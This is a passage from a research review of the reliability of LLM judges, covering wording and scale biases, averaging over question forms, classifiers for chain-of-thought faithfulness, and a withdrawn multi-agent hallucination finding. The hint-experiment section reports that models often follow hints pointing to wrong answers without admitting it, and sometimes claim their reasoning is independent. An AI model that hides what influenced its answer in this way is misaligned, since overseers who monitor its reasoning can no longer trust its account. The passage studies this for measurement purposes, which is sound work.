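The word term still combines the effect of the word with the effect of the verdict it expresses. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters, for example telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. The study varied the question, the letter that meant yes and the order of the options, which makes eight forms (2 × 2 × 2). If Y is +1 when the answer means yes and −1 when it means no, four averages over the eight forms give the separate effects.

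| Effect | Average over the eight forms |
|---|---|
| Stance | Y × (+1 for "approve", −1 for "oppose") |
| Label pull | Y × (+1 if A means yes, −1 if B does) |
| Position pull | Y × (+1 if the affirmative option comes first, −1 if last) |
| Verdict attachment | Y |

Each setting of one factor occurs equally often with every setting of the others, so the other factors' effects cancel in each average. The effect left in the last row is a preference for affirmative verdicts, regardless of what they affirm.

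### Main effects

The table shows five of the 23 configurations. The first three columns of figures come from the yes/no forms and the last from the lettered forms.

| Model and reasoning setting | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
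| Claude Sonnet 5, low | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 still had one after correcting for multiple testing and requiring an effect of at least 0.05. The results are less precise than the large number of calls might suggest, because the main analysis rests on only 18 dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 often didn't follow the answer format, so its yes/no figures come from 43% of the planned complete sets of forms.

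Huang's conclusion that a balanced yes/no test cannot detect verdict attachment is too strong. It rests on GPT-5.6-Luna looking nearly unbiased on the yes/no forms. A model that preferred affirmative verdicts would say "yes" to both questions, and the word term would show this unless something cancelled it. To cancel it, Luna would need an opposite preference of about −0.45 for the word "no", and its results with other labels show no sign of one. Luna had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02), and it preferred "I do" to "I do not" (+0.29). The instruction to translate a verdict into another label may itself produce some of the attachment.

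The result also depends on how the question is reversed. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, while its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Neutrality probably isn't the main explanation, because 97.5% of the models' free-text answers chose one course of action. But "approve" and "oppose" are imperfect opposites, since a neutral respondent could fairly say "no" to both.

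Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. When "yes" came first, a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens shrank Sonnet 4.5's bias from −0.91 to −0.22. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's position term fell from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word term barely changed. More reasoning lowered Luna's verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.22 without changing its yes/no bias. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Setting an effort level doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls.

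### Susceptibility and decisiveness

These averages depend on the choice of dilemmas, since wording hardly affects a model that is certain of its answer. To allow for this, Huang estimated each model's stance on each dilemma from ratings instead of yes/no answers. The model rated the acceptability of each course under 12 combinations of scale, wording and direction. The stance, θ, is the difference between the two average ratings and runs from −1 to 1. A logistic curve then links stance to the yes/no answers:

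p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The parameter m is susceptibility, the distance that the form of the question moves the model along the stance scale. The parameter s measures decisiveness. When s is small, the answers switch abruptly from nearly always one course to nearly always the other as θ passes zero.

If m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the two forms give 88% and 12% endorsement on a dilemma where the model favours neither course (θ = 0), a bias of 0.76. Where it strongly favours one course (θ = 0.8), both forms give more than 99% and the bias almost vanishes, even though the model is just as susceptible.

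Huang tested the fit by predicting Haiku 4.5's average bias on ten new dilemmas. The predicted word term was −0.44, and the observed term was −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37, and the observed term was −0.32, though reusing the old average would have predicted it better. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The fit helps explain why a bias appears on some items and not others, but it isn't accurate enough to correct single verdicts.

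The study asks for moral verdicts on questions with no agreed answer, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. Its crossed design also works for judging transcripts, because a judge that labels an answer "safe" or "unsafe" is also choosing a word from an ordered list, but its effect sizes don't apply there. Bias should be small on clear-cut transcripts and much larger on borderline ones, where notices about consequences also shifted verdicts most. Reversing a safety question may also change more than its form, because the word "safe" seemed to trigger a learned standard in Alloula and colleagues' judges.

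When the correct answer is known, a crossed design can also measure accuracy. *FramingQA* (2026) uses questions that name either the correct option or a wrong one, each in plain and negated form, so negating a question changes the right reply but keeps the named option the same.

### When 1 means excellent

Many judges give a number instead of a yes or no. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction of the scale affects the scores that seven judges gave to items from five benchmarks. They kept the criteria but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", then subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back.

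To account for random variation between runs, the team also ran the standard scale twice. The reversal deficit is the share of scores that match between the two standard runs minus the share that match between the standard and reversed scales. The table shows results for four judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings.

| Judge | Same scale, repeated | Scale reversed | Deficit |
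|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

The reversal accounts for far more of Gemma's disagreement than GPT-5.4's, because Gemma is much more repeatable. Without the repeated run, the two would look equally robust. The deficit exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. A larger model didn't reliably help, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a bigger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks. On BiGGen Bench, which grades many different skills with a separate rubric for each item, the reversal changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges.

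On SummEval, six judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which they could check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with its largest deficit on consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something external to check against, but the study didn't test this directly. The deficit counts only exact matches, so it doesn't show whether reversing the scale raised or lowered the scores, which matters for any attempt to cancel the effect.

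### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

The layout of a rubric can affect the scores even when the direction of the scale is fixed. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) started from a rubric that described scores 1 to 5 in ascending order. The researchers changed the order of the descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as a 5. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench for two of the five judges.

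| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer marked 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

These figures probably overstate the bias, because the study had no repeated baseline run. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the scores repeatable. But in Kim and colleagues' tests at that temperature, between 2% and 36% of scores still changed on an identical rerun, depending on the judge and benchmark.

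Checking agreement with people would not have revealed the changes. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 with the standard rubric and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the altered orders and labels. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as descending order or letter grades, because these sometimes raised the correlation. This is empirical tuning, and the best choice depends on the judge. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation slightly, to 0.575, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.534 to 0.518. Li and colleagues also warn that random order tends to reduce accuracy for every judge, but GPT-4o's correlation on this benchmark was highest with random order.

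A reference answer is different because it adds information. A reference marked 5 generally improved agreement with human scores, so not all the changes it caused were errors. References marked 1 to 4 pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges towards the reference's own score, much as earlier scores pulled some judges' ratings in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments.

Changing the labels can also shift the average score substantially. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey reports that one item averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale of 1 to 5 but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale of A to E. One possible reason is that models learn to treat high numbers as good, which conflicts with a scale where 5 means very sexist. One model also gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, but 4 when it scored several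 criteria together.

### Averaging over equivalent forms

Suppose that item i receives the score xᵢⱼ under form j of the question:

xᵢⱼ = qᵢ + fⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the quality of the item, fⱼ is the effect of the form, and eᵢⱼ is random noise. If the form effects sum to zero over a balanced set of J forms, the item's average score is:

x̄ᵢ = qᵢ + (1/J) Σ fⱼ + ēᵢ = qᵢ + ēᵢ

The form effect disappears without any labelled data, because no one has to estimate it. The cancellation comes from the choice of forms.

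Suppose an unbiased judge would call a borderline transcript safe on 60% of runs. The actual judge is biased towards the word "no" by 15 percentage points and towards the first option by 5.

| Question | Order of options | Calculation | Verdicts for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | yes, no | 60 − 15 + 5 | 50% |
| Is it safe? | no, yes | 60 − 15 − 5 | 40% |
| Is it unsafe? | yes, no | 60 + 15 − 5 | 70% |
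| Is it unsafe? | no, yes | 60 + 15 + 5 | 80% |

The average is 60%, as it should be. Swapping only the order of the options under the first question would give 45%, because the pull towards "no" would remain. Asking both questions with "yes" first would also give 60%, so under this model these two of the four forms are enough to remove the bias. The other two are needed only to identify its source.

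This approach depends heavily on the assumption that the errors sum to zero. If a judge is too lenient under every form, the average will be too lenient as well. Some sets of forms also give no reason to expect their errors to cancel. In Padolsey's example, the average of 1.68 and 3.17 is about 2.4, but nothing about numbers and letters implies that their errors are equal and opposite.

### When the form effect depends on the item

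Scale reversal shows how the method can fail. Suppose a judge adds a constant c to every score it gives on a 1-to-5 scale. An answer it would otherwise score q gets q + c on the standard scale. On the reversed scale the answer gets 6 − q + c, which converts back to q − c, so the two errors cancel when the scores are averaged.

Now suppose the judge is accurate on the standard scale but scores 20% of answers on the reversed scale as if 5 were still the best score. A perfect answer gets 5 on the standard scale. On the reversed scale, its converted score averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so the average over both directions is 4.6. By the same calculation, the worst possible answer gets 1.4 instead of 1, while an answer that deserves 3 still gets 3. Averaging pushes the scores towards the middle, and the standard scale alone would be more accurate. With equal numbers of good and bad answers,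 both directions would have the same mean, so comparing the means would not reveal the problem.

The additive assumption also fails in Huang's logistic model. With m = 0.2, s = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, the probability of endorsement would be 73% without a framing effect. The two forms give 95% and 27%, and their average of 61% is on the correct side of 50% but too close to it.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest this limitation matters in practice. Averaging the two directions improved accuracy over a single standard run in 17 of 21 tests on answer pairs. But averaging any two runs reduces noise and produces half-points that break ties. The team therefore compared one run in each direction with two runs in the same direction, for four judges on five benchmarks. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both two standard runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. On RewardBench, a set of answer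 pairs covering helpfulness and safety, mixing raised Gemma's accuracy by 2.8 points over two standard runs but only 0.2 over two reversed ones, so the larger gain may simply reflect Gemma doing better on that benchmark with the reversed scale.

### When certainty hides the bias

A judge whose answers are nearly always at 0% or 100% can pass a wording test and still be biased on items that are closer to a tie. Gemini 3 Flash had a word term of −0.06, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it. Huang's fit implies a bias of about −0.53 on a dilemma that is an exact tie for the model. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few dilemmas, and its interval reaches almost to zero. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had a word term near zero (+0.01), but 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it, so its result is much better evidence of robustness.

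Averaging does no harm in such a case. But a developer who tests the judge only on obvious transcripts may find no wording effect and then mistakenly use a single form of the question on ambiguous ones, so a useful test set needs borderline items.

An evaluation can also avoid answer codes altogether. Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words, and a second model recorded the decision in each answer. Transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stances from the ratings. This method removes the influence of words, labels and option order, but it requires a longer answer and a second model call.

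### What the extra calls cost

Using both directions of a scale doubles the number of calls, using all four yes/no forms quadruples it, and using all eight lettered forms multiplies it by eight. Repeating one form is no substitute, because random variation between repeats in Huang's ratings accounted for only about 10% of the variance across forms in the median configuration.

Evaluators can make fewer judge calls by concentrating them on items with unstable verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict never flipped on some questions but flipped 46% of the time on another. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which a small judge labels each response under three equivalent wordings, and only disagreements go to a panel of judges. However, a strong bias shared by all three wordings would produce agreement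 on the wrong label, and the response would not reach the panel.

Removing form effects doesn't always require extra calls. If the form effect is the same for every item, it cancels when an evaluator compares two systems using the same form. An evaluator who needs only an average over many transcripts can randomly assign each transcript one form, using every form equally often. The form effects then cancel on average across the dataset, with only one call per transcript. Individual scores are still biased, so random assignment doesn't help when the judge has to decide which transcripts to flag.

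## Metrics that count something other than what they name

A judge that gives the same verdict however its question is worded can still produce a misleading metric, because the question may not measure what the metric names. Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot whether it opens on Monday, and the chatbot replies with ticket prices. The rubric tells judges to fail any answer that makes a false claim about opening hours. A judge that applies this rule literally will pass the answer, which makes no such claim, while a judge that goes by the rule's intent will fail it for ignoring the question. Both judges may be consistent, but the literal one will report fewer failures.

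### Three ways to count an admission

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading it, which works only if the text shows what influenced the answer. One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check its chain of thought for an acknowledgment that the hint influenced the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches with such an acknowledgment. "Faithfulness" here concerns a model's account of its own reasoning, not whether an answer matches a source.

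Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this rate depends on the classifier that detects the admissions. The transcripts came from a companion experiment, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), in which 12 open-weight models answered 498 questions with and without hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Young took the 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer and ran three classifiers on all of them:

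- **Pattern matcher:** 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Any match counts as an admission, whatever the model writes next. The rate was 74.4%.
- **Pipeline:** the same patterns, followed by a panel of three LLM judges for the cases without a match. The rate was 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** a single judge for every case, asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it and did not merely mention it. The rate was 69.7%.

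The panel answered the same "load-bearing" question as Sonnet. The pipeline counts a case if the reasoning matches a pattern or if the panel finds that the reasoning depends on the hint, so it combines two standards, and its count can't be lower than the pattern matcher's.

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern matcher counts this as an admission, but Sonnet tends not to, because the model presents its analysis as independent. The model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so its claim of independence is probably false. Some changes of answer may be due to chance, though, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. Sonnet's standard is closer to what "admitting influence" means. But for someone monitoring the model, a bare mention of the hint might be enough to prompt a closer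 look.

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet for each type of hint. The last two columns give the number of cases that only one of them counted as an admission.

| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline only | Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
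| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

The two classifiers disagreed on 2,768 cases, or 27%. Their overall rates differed by only 12.9 points because many of the disagreements cancelled out. According to the pipeline, models admit to following the professor hint more often than any other, but according to Sonnet it is one of the two hints they admit to least.

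Young describes Sonnet as the stricter classifier, but the metadata row doesn't fit this description. Sonnet sometimes counted a vague phrase such as "expected format" as a reference to the answer key, which seems too lenient. The study has no human labels, so it can't show how accurately either classifier applied its own standard. The panel was also given only 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, less than the typical length for most of the models.

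The pattern matcher's rate is less certain than the other two because Young's figures for it average about 82% by hint type but 74.4% by model. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent across the two breakdowns.

### Rankings and earlier published rates

The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. The table shows six of the 12 models, with their ranks in brackets.

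| Model | Pattern matcher | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline minus Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) | +30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% (7) | 56.9% (10) | +23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) | +20.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% (5) | 84.9% (2) | +9.8 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) | −9.1 |

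Qwen3.5-27B falls from first to seventh largely because of the professor hints. In the companion study, Young reports that Sonnet found an admission in 24.2% of Qwen's cases with a professor hint, compared with 96.4% of those with a grader hint. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the pipeline's and Sonnet's rankings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

The mix of hints also affects the ranking, because a model's overall rate weights each type of hint by how often it changed that model's answers. If two models are equally candid about every type, Sonnet will still give a lower rate to the one swayed more often by the professor hints. Comparing models on one type of hint at a time avoids this problem.

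Comparisons with earlier studies are harder still. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which introduced these types of hint, put DeepSeek-R1's rate at 39%, while Young reports 74.8% and 94.8% for the same model. Young concludes that the three numbers measure different constructs, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Changing the classifier moved DeepSeek-R1's rate by 20 points on identical transcripts, but the gap between 39% and 74.8% could also come from Young's more explicit hints or from a newer version of the model. The data can't separate these causes, so the published rates don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 became more candid.

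Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range suggests uncertainty about a single quantity, but the two ends here come from different definitions. It would be clearer to report separately how often models mention the hint and how often they give it as a reason.

### Reasoning that leaves the hint out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to measuring faithfulness by whether a chain of thought mentions the hint that influenced the answer. They argue that a short text can't list every influence on an answer, so an omission may show that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced these chains of thought with an ellipsis, the answer often changed again, in up to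 60% of cases for one model, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed to it.

This is a different construct, though. A model might write a false argument for B because of the hint, and then choose B because of the argument. The reasoning would have contributed to the answer without revealing the hint to readers.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With professor hints, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B. They take this as a sign that the omissions reflect incomplete explanations. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples, whatever causes the omissions. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The result shows that the model sometimes mentions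 the hint, but it doesn't explain why the model usually omits it.

### A judge that counted reports of errors as errors

In most evaluations, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding because the judge had probably been counting a broader category than this.

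In the experiment, three AI agents planned a trip together. The planner wrote the itinerary, the booking agent arranged transport and a hotel, and the advisor covered weather and dining. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport, and gave the other two smaller errors. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another, called broadcasting, each agent saw everything the others wrote. A judge compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that any statement contradicted. The score was the share of facts flagged.

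A preprint from June 2026 reported that broadcasting raised this score from 0.492 to 0.658, and concluded that false information was spreading between agents. Rodrigues had not saved the outputs from those runs. A later version of the experiment, with saved outputs and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, showed a rise from 0.289 to 0.554.

The judge's instructions did not distinguish between making a false claim and reporting one. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge would flag the destination, even though the planner had caught the mistake.

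In October 2026, Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 saved outputs with three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For each fact, the judges decided whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, only attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value, or didn't mention the fact. An output that relied on a wrong value anywhere counted as asserting it, even if it also gave the correct one. Each case received the majority label. The table shows the results for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

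| What counts | No messages | Broadcasting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value only attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either of these | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Original judge's flags | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |

The planner and advisor wrote 50 of the scored outputs under broadcasting. According to the majority labels, none of these asserted the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source, and one gave the correct destination. The 95% interval for the change in asserted errors runs from −0.046 to +0.004, so there is no clear evidence that they rose or fell.

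The three judges reproduced the original result when Rodrigues merged the "asserted" and "attributed" labels, as the third row shows. The merged label covers what GPT-4o-mini had been asked to detect, which was anything in the output incompatible with the fact. It agreed well with GPT-4o-mini's flags on individual facts (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.71), so GPT-4o-mini had mostly answered its question correctly. A better judge would not have prevented the false conclusion, because the mistake was in the metric's definition.

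The re-scoring is strong evidence that reports accounted for most of the original increase. It is weaker evidence that broadcasting spread no errors, because only 10 broadcasting trials were available and no human has yet checked the labels. In November, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition, with two Claude models as judges. Asserted errors fell by 0.051 when both judges had to agree on an error but rose by 0.016 when one judge was enough. When the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B instead of Haiku, two of 40 planner and advisor outputs adopted the wrong destination. Even the least favourable of these results is far below the original increase of 0.265.

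### When the miscount depends on the condition

Broadcasting increased the miscount because agents that see each other's messages have more errors to report, and this distorted the comparison. An invented example shows how such a distortion can reverse a result.

| Invented counts per 100 outputs | Agents work alone | Agents share messages |
|---|---|---|
| Assert a falsehood | 20 | 10 |
| Only report someone else's falsehood | 5 | 40 |
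| Flagged by the judge | 25 | 50 |

Sharing messages halves the number of false assertions, but the judge's count doubles. In general:

change in flags = change in assertions + change in reports

In the example, this is 25 = −10 + 35. If agents had reported 15 falsehoods in each condition, the judge would have flagged 35 outputs in one condition and 25 in the other. Both counts would be too high, but the difference of 10 would be correct. Random mistakes by the judge would only add noise to the difference, but mistakes that depend on the condition bias it.

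Rodrigues also calculated how large this effect could be in the travel experiment. The planner and advisor wrote five of the eight scored outputs in each trial, and the booking agent's wrong destination and airport accounted for two of the six facts. Reports of these errors could therefore raise the score by at most 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. The judge's score rose by 0.204, almost the maximum possible without any agent adopting the error.

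In a follow-up with Claude Opus 5.5 agents and 16 trials per condition, broadcasting cut the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018 but raised the combined rate of assertions and reports from 0.345 to 0.573. Opus 5.5 was also the judge, but Claude Fable 5.1 found the same pattern. One likely reason for the fall in asserted errors is that the booking agent stopped presenting its wrong destination as fact once its teammates disagreed. A developer who relied on the combined rate would have rejected broadcasting, the better way to run the team. Training agents to lower that rate could also teach them not to report each other's mistakes.

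The same problem can arise wherever a judge's errors differ between the groups being compared. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao in which four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 labels, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts that they could reverse the apparent relationship.

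### Grain calibration

Rodrigues's labels separated two things that a single verdict had combined. Pita proposes a general method for doing this, called grain calibration, for constructs that a theory defines in terms of several conditions. The evaluator turns each condition into one or more yes/no questions about the text, called clauses. The judge answers each clause separately and quotes the words that support its answer. An explicit rule then combines the answers into a verdict.

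"Grain" is how finely the evaluator divides the construct. A clause that is too broad still hides a complex judgment, while clauses that are too narrow no longer correspond to anything in the theory.

The main test so far is *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026). It concerns "authority", one of the categories in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into types such as care, loyalty and authority. Merely naming a president does not make a text about authority in this sense. The text must take a stance on obedience or hierarchy, or judge someone's fitness to hold power. The rule uses four clauses:

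- **D:** the text refers to an authority or to the social order.
- **A₁:** it takes a stance on obedience, deference or order.
- **A₂:** it judges a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy.
- **A₃:** it takes a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values.

authority = (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃

"The president visited Porto" satisfies only D, so it doesn't count. "This president is unfit to govern" satisfies D and A₂, so it does.

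Pita compared this rule with a single prompt that contained the whole definition and produced one verdict. The recovery gap is the single prompt's F1 score minus that of the clauses and rule, both measured against human labels. The texts were 748 Reddit comments translated into European Portuguese. AMALIA is Portugal's publicly funded language model, with nine billion parameters.

| Model | Single prompt | Clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
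|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, instructions in Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, instructions in English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions in English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, instructions in English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

Pita had registered a prediction that AMALIA's gap would be at least 0.10 in both languages. On the 448 texts kept for this test, the gap was 0.358 in one language and 0.436 in the other.

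### What the recovery gap shows

Pita concludes that the theory accounts for only about half of AMALIA's performance, and that the rest probably comes from shortcuts such as associating certain words with authority. There is some evidence of shortcuts in AMALIA's mistakes. It wrongly applied the label to 46 test texts that every human annotator had rejected. Claude Fable 5 reviewed these and attributed 36 to surface cues, such as moral outrage near the name of someone powerful. But the review covers only mistakes, so it doesn't show how AMALIA reached its correct verdicts.

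A large gap can also mean that the model answers the clauses badly. When instructed in Portuguese, AMALIA found an authority or a reference to the social order in only 18% of the test texts, although half of the full corpus carries the "authority" label. Because AMALIA failed so often on the simplest clause, the rule would have performed badly even if the model had applied the theory perfectly when given the single prompt.

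AMALIA's single-prompt scores are also close to what a program would get by answering "yes" every time. Exactly half of the 748 texts carry the label, so such a program would score 0.667. AMALIA scored slightly above that with Portuguese instructions and slightly below it with English ones. The human labels are uncertain too, since the annotators disagreed about 317 of the 374 positive texts.

GPT-OSS-120B provides better support for the method. It did almost as well with the clauses as with the single prompt, so a capable model can apply the theory step by step with little loss of agreement. However, the test was not fully independent, because Pita had revised the prompts over seven rounds to better match human labels in English, apparently using the originals of the same texts. The two methods could also make different mistakes and still have similar F1 scores, so a small gap doesn't prove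 that they agree on individual texts.

For all three models, the rule agreed with human labels less often than the single prompt did, so the results don't show that clauses make verdicts more accurate. Clauses do let an evaluator see which condition led to a verdict and check the quotation behind it. That check is necessary, because Claude Fable 5 rated the quotations as at best partly grounded in 54% of the texts that AMALIA got wrong. A text search can detect invented quotations, but someone still has to decide whether a real one supports the answer.

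### The rule as a contestable choice

One could object that the method only moves the judgment from the model to the person who writes the clauses and the rule. Another researcher might require D in every case, or count criticism of a government's policies as a judgment of its fitness to govern.

Pita replies that the evidence can expose a bad set of clauses in the version of the method where the rule is a statistical model with weights fitted to human labels. A large recovery gap would suggest that something is missing. A weight near zero on a condition essential to the theory would suggest a badly written clause. If the answers to two supposedly separate clauses always changed together, the evaluator would have divided the construct in the wrong place.

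These checks help, but the first two depend on human labels, which can reflect the same shortcuts as the model's verdicts. Pita cites a study of speed-dating transcripts in which the judgments of ChatGPT and human raters matched each other more closely than either matched whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Fitting the weights to human labels also brings back some of the empirical tuning the method was meant to replace. The Portuguese study avoided this by using a rule with no weights, fixed before any work in Portuguese began. As a result, it couldn't use the check on weights, and its recovery gap doesn't show whether the rule is bad or the model answers the clauses badly.

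A better answer to the objection is that an explicit rule is easy to replace. If the evaluator saves the answer to each clause, anyone who disagrees with the rule can apply another one without running the judge again. Rodrigues's labels already allow this. A reader who counts any mention of a wrong destination as a failure can add the "attributed" cases back in and get the higher rate. In the hint experiment, one clause could cover whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and another whether it gives the hint as a reason for the answer. Researchers could then calculate both rates from the same data.

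Fixing the rule in advance also stops the analyst from choosing whichever version gives the preferred result. Rodrigues wrote down the labels and decision rules before running the three judges, and expected asserted errors to rise by 0.07 to 0.08. The judges' labels showed no such rise. The plan was in a private repository, and Rodrigues had already read some of the outputs, so it protects less than a public registration made before any data existed.

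Neither step can show that the underlying theory is right. Grain calibration is also unsuitable for constructs that researchers derive from the data as they go, because these have no prior conditions to turn into clauses. For a construct with no agreed theory, such as "helpfulness", the clauses would record one evaluator's definition.

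## How Arena-Hard Auto turns judgments into a ranking

An evaluator who uses clauses chooses the rule that combines a judge's answers into a verdict. Most benchmarks, including the popular Arena-Hard Auto, leave that choice to the judge and then combine its verdicts into a ranking of models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard Auto from 500 difficult prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of anonymous models.

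*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking like this can look precise and still be largely noise. It reports that some judges' overall verdicts were only weakly related to their own rubric scores. That doesn't show the ranking is noise, because a judge can depart from its rubric consistently.

### From verdicts to ratings

In the original version of the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314. It chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". It judges each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

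Suppose 100 verdicts on a model are 50 strong wins, 25 slight wins, 10 ties, 10 slight losses and 5 strong losses. The benchmark counts each strong verdict three times and each tie as half a win and half a loss. The model therefore has 150 + 25 + 5 = 180 wins and 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 losses, which is a win rate of 86%. Without the triple weight, it would be 80%.

The benchmark then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the scale of Elo, the rating system for chess, the formula is:

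P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the example, the odds of 6 to 1 put the model 400 × log₁₀ 6 = 311 points above the baseline. The formula turns this back into a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−311/400)), or 86%.

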